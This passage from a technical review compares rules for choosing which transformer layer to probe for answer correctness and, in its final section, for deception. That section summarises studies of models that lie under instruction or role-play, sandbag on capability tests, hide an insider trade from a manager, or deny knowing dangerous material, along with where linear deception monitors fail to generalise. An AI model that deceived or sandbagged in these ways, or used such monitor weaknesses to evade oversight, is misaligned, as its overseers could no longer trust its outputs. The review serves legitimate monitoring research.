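FEPoID improves on choosing the layer with the highest ID, with gains of 0.041 on Llama and 0.046 on Mistral for question answering. It scored higher in eight of the ten combinations of model and question set and tied in the other two. The largest gains were on HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts, and where the highest ID often fell in a very late layer. This is good evidence that the late peak is the wrong layer to probe for correctness.

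The comparison with validation loss is much closer, with FEPoID ahead by 0.0003 AUROC on Llama and 0.0074 on Mistral. A single AUROC near 0.75, measured on 8,000 answers, half of them true, has a standard error of about 0.005, so the difference on Llama is well within sampling error. Validation loss did clearly better for Llama on one question set, TriviaQA, where it led to a probe with an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.752 for FEPoID.

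Results for other models follow the same pattern:

| Model | FEPoID | Highest ID | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.7895 | 0.7373 | 0.7853 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7542 | 0.7238 | 0.7536 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.7061 | 0.6476 | 0.7105 |

On question answering, FEPoID does about as well as a rule that trains a probe at every layer. That is still impressive because FEPoID uses no labels, and it supports the idea that the middle peak tends to fall near the layers where correctness is easy to decode.

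FEPoID has a clearer advantage on the summaries. It beats validation loss by 0.017 on Llama and by 0.060 on Mistral. On Mistral, choosing the layer with the highest ID or the lowest curvature also beats validation loss. Wang and colleagues conclude that validation loss is less reliable for this task. The evidence comes from only two datasets, both labelled by an automatic fact-checking model. The Llama scores are also so close to chance that the choice of layer hardly matters there.

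A rule for choosing a layer needs testing on more than one model. For example, choosing by curvature came within 0.006 of FEPoID for question answering on Mistral, but was 0.028 behind on Llama.

### How much the rule saves

FEPoID was the fastest rule, taking about 10 seconds per question set, compared with 30 for validation loss. RankMe took 27 seconds, curvature 45 and the gradient rules 58. Every method also requires first collecting the activations from all the layers.

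FEPoID saves little work in these experiments, because the researcher still needs labelled answers to train the final probe. Once those labels exist, comparing the layers directly takes another 20 seconds. The rule would be more useful if there were too few labels for a reliable validation set, or if the final detector needed no labels. Wang and colleagues did not test FEPoID in either case.

Validation loss may also be an unnecessarily weak baseline. A probe can rank answers well and still have a high loss, for instance because its probabilities are too extreme. Since the final score is an AUROC, a researcher could instead choose the layer with the highest validation AUROC.

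Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, did something similar. They repeatedly trained a probe at each layer on four-fifths of the training data and computed its AUROC on the remaining fifth. Scoring all the layers took about 30 seconds for 5,000 examples. They then averaged the predictions of the probes from the five best layers. Across three models and three datasets, this combination had an average AUROC of 0.954, versus 0.952 for the single best layer picked with hindsight. A direct search can therefore do very well when labels are available.

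### The missing middle layer

The simplest alternative to FEPoID is to choose the middle layer, 16 of 32, without looking at any data, and train a probe there. Wang and colleagues do not include this in their comparisons. One of their baselines, EigenScore, uses the middle layer, but it scores answers by how much repeated samples vary, not with a trained probe. They also compare FEPoID with the last layer, which is a weak baseline because probes often do worse there.

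FEPoID usually selects a middle layer, so without that baseline we can't tell how much of its success comes from the ID curve and how much comes from avoiding the early and late layers.

Lee, Seo and Lim do report a fixed middle layer:

| Layer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last | 0.918 |
| Middle | 0.941 |
| Best with hindsight | 0.952 |

In their experiments, no rule that picks a single layer could have beaten the middle layer by more than 0.011 on average. But their models read correct and incorrect answers that the datasets supplied, while Wang and colleagues' models wrote their own. When Lee, Seo and Lim took the direction that separated correct from incorrect supplied answers and applied it to answers a model had written itself, its AUROC fell to 0.477. The choice of layer seems to matter more for a model's own answers, so the middle layer might do worse on them, but this would need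 to be tested on the same data.

A small experiment on images suggests that FEPoID does not always select a middle layer. Wang and colleagues applied it to a transformer that classifies photographs, where accuracy rises until the last layer. The ID rose until the second-to-last layer, which FEPoID selected. Choosing the layer with the highest ID would have given the same result, though.

They also trained linear probes on the selected layer of Llama-3.1-8B and the three layers on either side of it. The selected layer had the highest score on three of the five question sets and was within 0.003 of the highest on the other two. It also did well on tasks that require some grasp of meaning, such as spotting a randomly replaced word. However, scores on that task ranged only from 0.817 to 0.825 across the seven layers, and scores on news topics hardly varied. These tests show that FEPoID selects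 a layer in a range that works well, but they don't show how it compares with a fixed choice outside those seven layers.

Wang and colleagues designed FEPoID after examining ID curves "across models and benchmarks", then evaluated it on the question sets whose curves they present. A rule designed around a pattern tends to look good on the data where the pattern was found. The results for summaries, smaller models and images are therefore more persuasive than the main question-answering table, even though they involve fewer comparisons. A stronger test would fix $w$ in advance and apply the rule to models and labels not used to design it.

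### Better detection with the same dimension

Wang and colleagues' most informative result about intrinsic dimension comes from changing the token instead of the layer. When they cut each answer off after its first sentence and read the activation there, their probes became much better but the intrinsic dimension barely changed. A simple program finds the first full stop that isn't part of a decimal number, abbreviation, initial or ellipsis, so choosing where to cut needs no labels either.

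With layers chosen by FEPoID, changing the token raised the probes' average AUROC by 0.150 on Llama and by 0.016 on Mistral, which usually stops after one sentence. Choosing the layer by FEPoID instead of the highest ID had raised it by 0.041 on Llama and 0.046 on Mistral. Whether the token or the layer rule matters more therefore depends on how the model writes.

To find out what had improved, Wang and colleagues measured how well the true and false answers separated. One measure was the silhouette score, which compares an answer's distance from others with the same label to its distance from those with the opposite label. A score of 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. For Llama, with and without the cut, the results on three of the question sets were:

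| Question set | Silhouette, last token | Silhouette, first sentence | AUROC, last token | AUROC, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsiLoQA | 0.012 | 0.261 | 0.786 | 0.921 |
| TriviaQA | 0.006 | 0.101 | 0.752 | 0.878 |
| HotpotQA | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.781 | 0.829 |

On PsiLoQA and TriviaQA, the two groups moved apart, but the dimension of the cloud did not change substantially. On HotpotQA, the silhouette score stayed at zero but the probe still improved, presumably because it can use a small difference along a few directions that hardly affects overall distances.

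Some of the improvement comes from cutting the text after the first sentence. Semantic entropy does not use activations, yet its average AUROC on Llama rose from 0.531 to 0.749 when it compared only first sentences. The sentences that Llama adds after its answer make several kinds of detector less accurate. Cutting them works because these models usually answer straight away. For a model that reasons at length before answering, the end of the first sentence would be the wrong place to read.

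Two clouds with similar ID gave very different detection scores, so ID does not measure how easily a probe can read correctness. These results do not rule out FEPoID, which compares layers at one token and uses the peak only as a reference point. But the height of that peak does not show whether the researcher is reading the wrong token. The researcher therefore has to choose the token first, by looking at what the model writes, before the ID curve can help choose a layer.

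## How the best depth differs between architectures and model sizes

A peak in the ID curve and a good probing layer can both fall near the middle of a network without being connected. To test for a connection, we need to compare models whose peaks fall at different depths. If the peak marks the stage at which truth becomes readable, a model with an unusually late peak should also have a late best probing layer.

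### Where the peak falls in different models

In OPT-6.7B, the peak begins about ten layers later than in the other four 32-layer models that Cheng and colleagues measured. OPT marks a token's position by adding a vector to the token's starting vector, whereas the others rotate vectors inside the attention mechanism. OPT also uses a different activation function and was trained on different text, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference delays the peak.

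Cheng and colleagues found a strong correlation between an earlier start to the phase of high intrinsic dimension and better next-word prediction. They compared only five models, and OPT, which is far from the rest, could account for much of the correlation. A smaller and a larger Pythia model also had a peak in intrinsic dimension, so size doesn't determine whether a peak appears.

All five models have a second rise in ID near the end, usually lower than the first. In OLMo-7B the two are equally high, so a small difference between samples could change whether a rule that picks the layer with the highest ID chooses one in the middle or one near the end.

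Joshi and colleagues found that larger models tend to peak earlier. They also found that the curves for different model sizes are highly correlated when plotted against relative depth, so the shift is probably modest. The peaks are clearer in the feed-forward outputs than in the residual stream, and they appear only where a model answers well above the baseline. A model that can't do the task may therefore have no clear peak.

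*Latent Semantic Manifolds* compares the height of the peak, not its position. It covers a small and a larger version of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, with 12 to 48 layers and vectors of 768 to 2,048 entries. Across the six models, the TwoNN estimate peaked between 19.2 and 22.1, and the MLE between 23.1 and 29.8. Similar heights don't help anyone choose a layer, because two models can both peak at 20 at quite different depths. The clouds also contained every token of each passage, about 1,800 vectors per layer, and samples of that size make high dimensions look closer together than they are.

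### Models that collapse in the middle

In some models, dimensionality seems to dip rather than peak. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, studied 25 models and counted how many principal components are needed to cover a given share of the variance at each layer. In the Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2 models, the number declined gradually with depth. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, it collapsed in the middle layers, where a few components covered even 95% of the variance, and rose again only in the last layers.

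Pythia-6.9B appears in both this study and that of Cheng and colleagues, who found a peak in its middle layers. Both results can be right, because a few very large coordinates can account for nearly all the variance. Li and Subramani found that the collapse coincides with such outliers. The largest activation in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

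The choice of token may explain why the outliers matter in one study and not the other. Many models give the first token of a prompt an enormous vector, and GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 normally add no special opening token, so the first word of a sentence gets that vector. Li and Subramani measured words within complete sentences, which can include first words, whereas a cloud made only of the last tokens of 20-token passages can't include them. Excluding first words would also explain why Schulte and Rügamer, who used last tokens, saw spectral entropy rise in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B.

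Despite the collapse, linear probes for grammatical features such as tense and number stayed around 90% to 100% accurate on English in all layers. But changing those features by adding a vector to the activations worked less well in the collapsed layers. These features are easy and often visible in the word itself, so truth might behave differently. Still, a sharp fall in a linear measure of dimension is not by itself a reason to avoid a layer.

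### The best layer for correctness in eleven models

Cho and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of the best layers for probing correctness. They had every model read correct and incorrect answers supplied for the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. They then trained a linear probe on the last token at every layer, keeping all the answers to a question together in either the training or the test data.

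| Model | Instruction-tuned? | Best layer | Number of layers | Depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | No | 11 | 12 | 100% | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-Medium (355M) | No | 23 | 24 | 100% | 0.84 |
| GPT-2-Large (774M) | No | 35 | 36 | 100% | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | 8 | 16 | 56% | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 12 | 28 | 46% | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 16 | 32 | 53% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Yes | 16 | 28 | 61% | 0.91 |
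| Qwen2-7B | Yes | 20 | 28 | 75% | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 32 | 48 | 69% | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Yes | 15 | 26 | 62% | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 23 | 32 | 75% | 0.92 |

The layer numbers start from 0, so layer 11 is the last layer of a 12-layer model.

The three GPT-2 models do best at the last layer and the other eight at 46% to 75% depth, so no fixed depth suits all eleven. In Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC rises from 0.59 at layer 0 to 0.92 at layer 16, then falls to 0.87 at layer 31, the last layer. In the GPT-2 models, AUROC is about 0.07 to 0.11 lower in the middle than at the last layer. Smaller differences in the table are less reliable because the scores vary by 0.01 to 0.04 between test splits, and several neighbouring layers may be about equally good.

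Researchers might also be able to carry over relative depth at most from one model to another, because probes don't transfer well. A probe trained on GPT-2 scored 0.59 on GPT-2-Medium's activations, while GPT-2-Medium's own probe scored 0.68 under the same procedure. The GPT-2-Medium probe scored 0.50 on GPT-2, and probes transferred between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B scored at or below chance.

### Size or instruction tuning

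Cho and colleagues write that the best layer moves earlier as models grow, but their table supports this only when GPT-2 is compared with the other models. As size increases, the best depth goes from 56% to 46% and then 53% in the Llama models, and from 61% to 75% and then 69% in the Qwen models. The three GPT-2 models all do best at the last layer, although the largest is six times the size of the smallest.

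Size may not explain the contrast with GPT-2 either. Every model in the study below one billion parameters is a base model, and every larger one is instruction-tuned, so Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning. GPT-2 is also several years older than the other models and was trained on much less text.

Other studies suggest that truth can be readable before the end of the network without tuning. Marks and Tegmark found a truth direction at layer 15 of the 40-layer base model LLaMA-2-13B, though they used simpler statements than TruthfulQA's and chose the layer differently. Tuning may not move the ID peak much. When Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on exam questions, its peak grew higher but stayed near layer 16.

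Comparing a base model with its tuned version is harder when each writes its own answers. Wang and colleagues' probes, with layers chosen by FEPoID, did better on base Llama-3.1-8B than on the tuned version at the last token, but slightly worse at the end of the first sentence (0.858 for the base model and 0.875 for the tuned version). A fair test of tuning would give both versions the same prewritten answers and compare probes at every layer.

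### Low dimension against peak dimension

Cho and colleagues also estimated the ID at each layer, using the MLE with 5 to 20 neighbours. On average, it peaked at 10% to 20% depth, before the fall to between 8 and 12 at the best probe layer. Here are the results for the GPT-2 models at five depths:

| Model | Measure | 0% depth | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | AUROC | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
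| GPT-2 | ID | 24.3 | 18.7 | 14.2 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| GPT-2-Medium | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-Medium | ID | 32.1 | 24.6 | 18.3 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-2-Large | AUROC | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2-Large | ID | 41.2 | 28.9 | 21.4 | 14.7 | 11.8 |

This conflicts with the results for FEPoID, which finds good layers at a peak. In a 32-layer model, 10% to 20% depth is roughly layers 3 to 6. Probes there would probably do badly, because the GPT-2 probes scored only about 0.65 even at 25% depth.

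Choosing the layer with the lowest ID would be just as risky. Across the whole study, lower ID went with higher AUROC, but the correlation was only −0.43, which means ID accounts for 18% of the variance in AUROC. Some of that correlation may reflect depth. In GPT-2-Large, the five ID values in the table have a correlation of −0.99 with AUROC, but depth correlates with AUROC just as strongly, so any quantity that fell steadily from layer to layer would look equally good.

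Cho and colleagues argue that the direction in which correct and incorrect answers differ matters more than the dimension of the cloud of activations. They used partial least squares, which finds the directions along which the activations covary most with the labels, and trained probes on different numbers of these directions. Every model did best with two to eight directions. Adding more made the probes worse, presumably because the extra directions carried mostly noise. GPT-2's AUROC fell from 0.758 with three directions to 0.621 with 32, while Qwen2.5-14B's fell by only about 0.01.

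The best number of directions for a model varies with the dataset. In a second test on Qwen2-7B, it was 12 on TruthfulQA, 5 on a fact-checking set, 3 on science questions and 2 on common-sense questions. The layer matters more than the number of directions. In the model tested with every combination of the two, AUROC with five directions ranged from 0.52 at layer 0 to 0.92 at layer 23. At layer 23, going from one direction to five raised AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.92. This comparison somewhat overstates the layer's importance, since few people would consider probing layer 0.

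The two studies agree that choosing the layer with the highest ID can be a mistake. In Mistral-7B, Cho and colleagues saw the ID climb from 25 at layer 25 to more than 80 at layers 30 to 32, well after the best probe layer at 23. Choosing the highest ID would have selected a layer at the end of the network, which is the mistake Wang and colleagues designed FEPoID to avoid.

### What could reconcile the two results

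The studies share two models, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, so architecture can't fully explain why their best depths differ. The studies also use different estimators, texts, questions and sources for the answers.

The choice of estimator probably matters least. Wang and colleagues used TwoNN and Cho and colleagues used the MLE, but the two methods gave closely matching curves from layer 1 onwards in the six-model comparison. The MLE gave inflated values at layer 0, so the decline that Cho and colleagues report may start too high. That inflation can't explain why the intrinsic dimension keeps falling after 25% depth.

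The way TruthfulQA pairs its answers could matter more. Each question appears with both a correct and an incorrect answer, so an activation's nearest neighbour may come from the other answer to the same question. Suppose the true dimension is 20 and we use ten neighbours. The average logarithm in the MLE formula should then be about 1/20. If the paired answer is half as far away as the tenth neighbour, that one distance lowers the estimate to about 9. This effect would be weak in early layers, where the last token's activation mostly reflects the token itself, and stronger once the activation also contains information about the question. The estimated ID would therefore fall as the model processed the question, even if the cloud had not otherwise changed.

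No one has tested this explanation, but it would be easy to test by estimating the ID again with only one answer per question. Wang and colleagues used a single generated answer to each question, which avoids the problem of paired answers.

The ID curve can change with the input texts. The peak near layer 16 in Llama-3-8B was measured on exam questions. Cho and colleagues got their best probe at the same layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, but the ID is well past its peak there on their average curve. So "probe at the peak" and "probe where the ID is low" could both lead to the same layer, depending on the texts.

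The best layer may also depend on whether the model wrote the answers itself. A model reading a supplied answer only has to recognise an error, but a model that writes its own answer has usually settled on it. Cho and colleagues compared the two cases in Qwen2-7B, using multiple-choice questions so that they could score the answers exactly. At layer 20, their detector had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the model's own. They did not report whether another layer would have done better on the model's own answers, so the depths in their table may not apply to a model monitored in use.

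Cho and colleagues chose each model's best layer using only TruthfulQA. Wang and colleagues found that the same model's best layer varies substantially between question sets, so some of the differences between models in the table might change with another set of questions.

### Testing whether the peak and the best layer move together

Wang and colleagues report scores for five models and five question sets, which allow a rough check of how often two rules select the same layer. Two rules with the same AUROC to four decimal places almost certainly selected the same layer. By this test, FEPoID and the lowest validation loss selected the same layer in 7 of the 25 combinations of model and question set when the probes read the last token.

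If both rules picked layers at random from the whole network, they would agree about once. But both tend to pick middle layers. Random picks from the same eight middle layers would agree about three times, and from the same four layers about six times. The seven matches could therefore come from two rules that favour the same narrow band of layers but otherwise choose independently.

The same method shows that the height of the late peak depends on the prompt, even within the same model. The first effective peak was also the highest point of the curve in 8 of 15 cases for the three question sets that come with a supporting passage, but in none of the 10 cases for the two sets without one.

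FEPoID also needs some adjustment for network size. The look-ahead distances that Wang and colleagues chose are all about a fifth to a quarter of the model's layers, so it may be better to set the distance as a fraction of the number of layers.

OPT would provide a much stronger test, because its ID peak and the layers where abstract features become readable both come late. If the best layer for correctness were also late, a general tendency toward the middle layers could hardly explain the match. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues included an OPT model. The GPT-2 results are evidence against a match, because the ID peak was in the middle layers in the six-model comparison, but the best probes for correctness were at the end.

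### Mixture-of-experts, state-space and reasoning models

The studies compared here do not report on mixture-of-experts or state-space models. Mixture-of-experts models choose between alternative feed-forward blocks for each token, so tokens that take different routes could form separate clusters, which would affect the distances between neighbours. State-space models carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention, so the last token may take in its context at different depths.

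Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so the last token of the question, a token in the middle of the reasoning and the last token of the answer could each have a different ID curve and best layer. Dimofte and colleagues found a wide plateau with their maze probes in GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts reasoning model, but this doesn't show whether an ID peak would have led a researcher to that plateau.

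## Placing probes for deception and hidden intent

Deception is harder to label than correctness, because the label depends on what the model believes and why it said something else. Clear natural examples are rare, so most studies make their own. They instruct a model to lie, give it a character with a reason to lie, or fine-tune it on false answers. A probe trained on such examples may learn to detect the instruction, the character or the fine-tuning instead of deception.

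Von Klinski and colleagues tested published probes for this problem on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model answered each factual question twice, once as its usual helpful self and once as a character such as a flat-earther. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone gave away the label. In the second, both answers followed the character's prompt. These are the AUROCs for five of the probes:

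| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True facts, after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| The reply to "Did you lie?" after an honest or deceptive answer | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
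| Plain true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |

The two probes whose scores held steady were trained on data in which the prompt didn't reveal the label. The other three had learned partly from the prompt. Each probe read the same layer in both tests, so a poor choice of layer can't explain why some scores fell.

### Which layers researchers read

The first probe in the table comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), the starting point for much of the later work. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, after an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The statement is the same in both cases, so the probe can learn only from how the instruction changes the activations. The probe reads layer 22 of 80 and averages its scores over the tokens of the response.

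Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on role-play, on a simulated trader that acts on an insider tip and hides this from its manager, and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. They still considered the probe too unreliable to be a robust defence against deception, partly because it also flagged some honest responses.

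Layer 22 was chosen for its performance on role-play data, so the role-play score is not an independent test of that layer. The insider-trading and sandbagging scores are better evidence that the choice generalizes to other kinds of deception.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) reproduced the role-play result, with an AUROC of 0.963, then applied the same method to two Qwen3 models from Alibaba. These models often give false answers about subjects censored in China, such as the Tiananmen protests, but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge and that training taught them to suppress it. Nobody has to tell them to lie, so they are a more natural test than role-play.

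Casademunt and colleagues tried ten pairs of instructions at every layer and chose layer 47 of 64 for Qwen3-32B and layer 20 of 36 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Even with the best of 640 combinations, the Qwen3-32B probe had an AUROC of only 0.791 on role-play and 0.606 on TruthfulQA. These scores are optimistic because the researchers used the same datasets to choose the combination. Searching every layer therefore did not reproduce the Llama probe's success.

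On the censored questions, the probe for the larger model flagged 85.7% of untruthful answers but also 43.0% of truthful ones. The probe for the smaller model flagged 68.7% of untruthful answers and 3.2% of truthful ones. Asking the larger model to check its own answer worked much better than the probe, with balanced accuracy of 86.3% against 71.3%. For the smaller model, the two methods were about equal. The chosen instructions were to give accurate or inaccurate information, and the labels recorded whether the answer was accurate, so these probes were closer to falsehood detectors than intent detectors.

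The depths that researchers have used for deception probes vary widely:

| Model | Layer | Depth | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 22 of 80 | 28% | Best score on role-play |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15 of 32 | 47% | Best transfer between datasets in an earlier study |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 20 of 42 | 48% | Trial of three layers |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 20 of 36 | 56% | Search over all layers and ten instructions |
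| Qwen3-32B | 47 of 64 | 73% | Search over all layers and ten instructions |

Some of this variation comes from the data. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined slightly towards the end. Probes on the larger models did well, but those on models with 1.5 billion parameters stayed at chance.

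*Rift* (2026) reports the opposite for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science with an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer. However, all the lies came from the same prompt template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may be detecting the template. That would also explain why the layer hardly mattered, since the words in the prompt are available from the first layer.

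### How much the layer matters

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, compared the choice of layer with other choices. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the tokens and the layer, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. They repeated this on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

| Choice | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
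|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Shares of variance exaggerate the contrast because variance is measured in squared units. Taking square roots gives the typical size of each effect. In Gemma, changing the instructions moved the AUROC about five times as much as changing the layer did ($\sqrt{70.6/2.7} \approx 5.1$). In Llama, it moved the AUROC about three and a half times as much.

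The Gemma comparison also covered only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, all between 48% and 74% depth. If scores level off in the middle of the network, these three layers will give similar results. Adding a layer near the input would probably have made depth look much more important. The scores were also pooled over three kinds of deception. If one kind is easier to detect in earlier layers and another in later layers, the two effects partly cancel and the layer's share shrinks.

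The instructions unsurprisingly matter most, because they define the two classes. A probe trained on "tell a white lie" learns a different distinction from one trained on "conceal what you know". The comparison is therefore between changing what the probe should detect and changing where it reads.

Probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception provide better evidence that the layer was not the main problem. At layer 20 of Gemma, these probes had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, while the default instruction probe averaged only 0.689. Honest and deceptive responses were therefore almost perfectly separable at that layer on those nine datasets, but the default probe had learned the wrong direction.

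The prompts in one dataset pressure models to say things that they have shown elsewhere they know are false. The default probe scored 0.374 on this dataset, worse than chance. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks about an aircraft's known faults. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it had learned to detect answers that go against what the role calls for. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same dataset.

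Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. The second figure is inflated because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the test data. When they instead chose a probe on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other, it ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance, so a large part of the gain is probably real.

### Different lies, different directions

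A probe can fail on a new kind of deception because that kind is readable only at another layer, and moving the probe would then help. Alternatively, the new kind might be readable at the same layer as the deception the probe was trained on, but along a different direction. The probe then needs different training data. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) attributes the failures in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to differing directions.

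Probes on these models reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but failed when the writing style changed. Training on examples in several styles restored the average AUROC to about 0.98, even on styles absent from the training data. Kumar also found that a single direction achieved an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five or more directions recovered the signal. Removing the model's uncertainty about the next word from the data changed the AUROC by at most 0.004, so the probes weren't simply tracking that uncertainty.

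Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, held the layer fixed and changed only the directions available to the probe. They used layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where Ying and colleagues had found the best transfer between datasets. They trained a probe on role-play and tested it on the insider-trading and sandbagging data. They then split the role-play activations into principal components and searched for a small set of components that would make the same training data transfer better:

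| Test set | Role-play probe, all directions | Role-play probe, selected components | Probe trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding an insider trade in a report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

The search needed labelled examples from the new domain, so it shows what is possible at layer 15 but isn't a practical method. On average, 14 or 15 components were enough to recover most of the lost performance without moving the probe. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe each component and rate how well it would generalise. This method needs no labels from the new domain, and it raised the insider-trading score to 0.881 but the sandbagging score only to 0.662.

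The probe did much worse on both of these test sets when Yoo and Skapars chose the same number of components in order of variance. This is a problem for choosing layers by geometry, because the highest-variance directions largely determine spectral entropy and the distances between neighbours. A layer's ID or entropy could change a great deal without affecting the lower-variance directions that a deception probe needs, or stay the same while those directions changed.

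Training can also change the directions that probes detect. Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred much better between ordinary truth and sycophancy in base models than in chat models. They infer that chat training moves sycophancy into directions more separate from other kinds of truth. A layer where one probe works for both in a base model may therefore need two probes in the chat version.

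Other results suggest that depth matters for some lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared two depths of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They chose 20% because an earlier benchmark had used it, and 66% because Boxo and colleagues had found the best detection in the middle-to-late layers. They trained a linear probe on DolusChat, a dataset of invented, exaggerated and incomplete answers, and tested it on four other kinds of lie:

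- In the convincing game, the model tries to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In the gender secret, the model has learned the user's gender in training and denies knowing it.
- In the harmful choice, the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about dangerous biology or hacking, although it had earlier picked the right one.
- In the knowledge denial, the model claims not to know how to do something dangerous, although it does.

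The last two columns of the table show results for a probe trained on the same kind of lie. It reads the activation after the question "Was your last response deceptive?", with the reply "No" already filled in.

| Kind of lie | DolusChat probe, 20% depth | DolusChat probe, 66% depth | Same-lie probe, 20% depth | Same-lie probe, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
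| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmful choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Knowledge denial | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the best depth depends on the kind of lie, and that the two harm-related kinds are easier to separate early. The scores for the harmful choice don't support the second conclusion. The deeper layer's AUROC of 0.31 is further from chance than the earlier layer's 0.64, and reversing the probe's scores would raise it to 0.69. The deeper layer therefore appears to separate the answers slightly better, but in the opposite direction to the one learned on DolusChat. The same-lie probe also did better at the deeper layer, although it read a different token.

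The knowledge-denial scores are almost completely reversed at both depths, so changing the layer would not have helped. A researcher who compared only the DolusChat scores would see a strong effect of depth on the harmful choice and none on the knowledge denial, but both failures come mainly from the probe's direction.

The type of lie in the training data also mattered, and the best type depended on depth. For the convincing game, training on exaggerations worked best at 20% depth and training on inventions worked best at 66%. For the harmful choice, inventions worked best at 20% and omissions at 66%. Mixing all three types was never best. Moustafa and colleagues tested only these two depths. They also ran no significance tests, so small differences may be noise.

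### Models trained to answer wrongly

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) measured the shape of the whole cloud of activations at each layer, which none of the studies above did. It covered five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. Each model had two fine-tuned versions, one trained on correct answers ("honest") and the other on plausible wrong ones ("dishonest"). The probe's task was to tell the two versions' activations apart.

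In four of the five models, the probe reached a perfect AUROC within the first three layers. The fifth, Pythia-1.4B, reached 0.9997 at layer 23. Zolfaghari also calculated the effective rank at each layer and the Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between the two groups' averages with the spread inside each group.

Neither effective rank nor the Fisher ratio identified the layers where the probe first succeeded. Effective rank fell from 389 at layer 0 to about 1 at layer 2 in Llama-3.1-8B and stayed at or above 94 in Gemma-2-9B, yet the probe was perfect in both models. The Fisher ratio grew with depth in every model. In Gemma-2-9B it peaked at the last layer, 42, although the probe had been perfect since layer 3. Choosing the layer with the highest Fisher ratio would have placed the probe at the end of the network with no gain in AUROC. Computing the ratio also requires labels.

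The very low ranks may come from how Zolfaghari averaged the tokens. Suppose the first token has a vector of length 1,000 and the others have length 1. The first token then contributes a vector of length 50 to the average over a 20-token text, and one of length 25 over a 40-token text. Texts of different lengths would therefore differ greatly along a single direction, which would push the effective rank towards one regardless of what the model had learned about honesty. Recomputing the ranks without the first token would test this.

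The probe probably did not detect dishonesty. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two further versions of each model on random sets of data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell the two versions apart almost perfectly from layer 1, so fine-tuning alone creates differences that a probe can detect.

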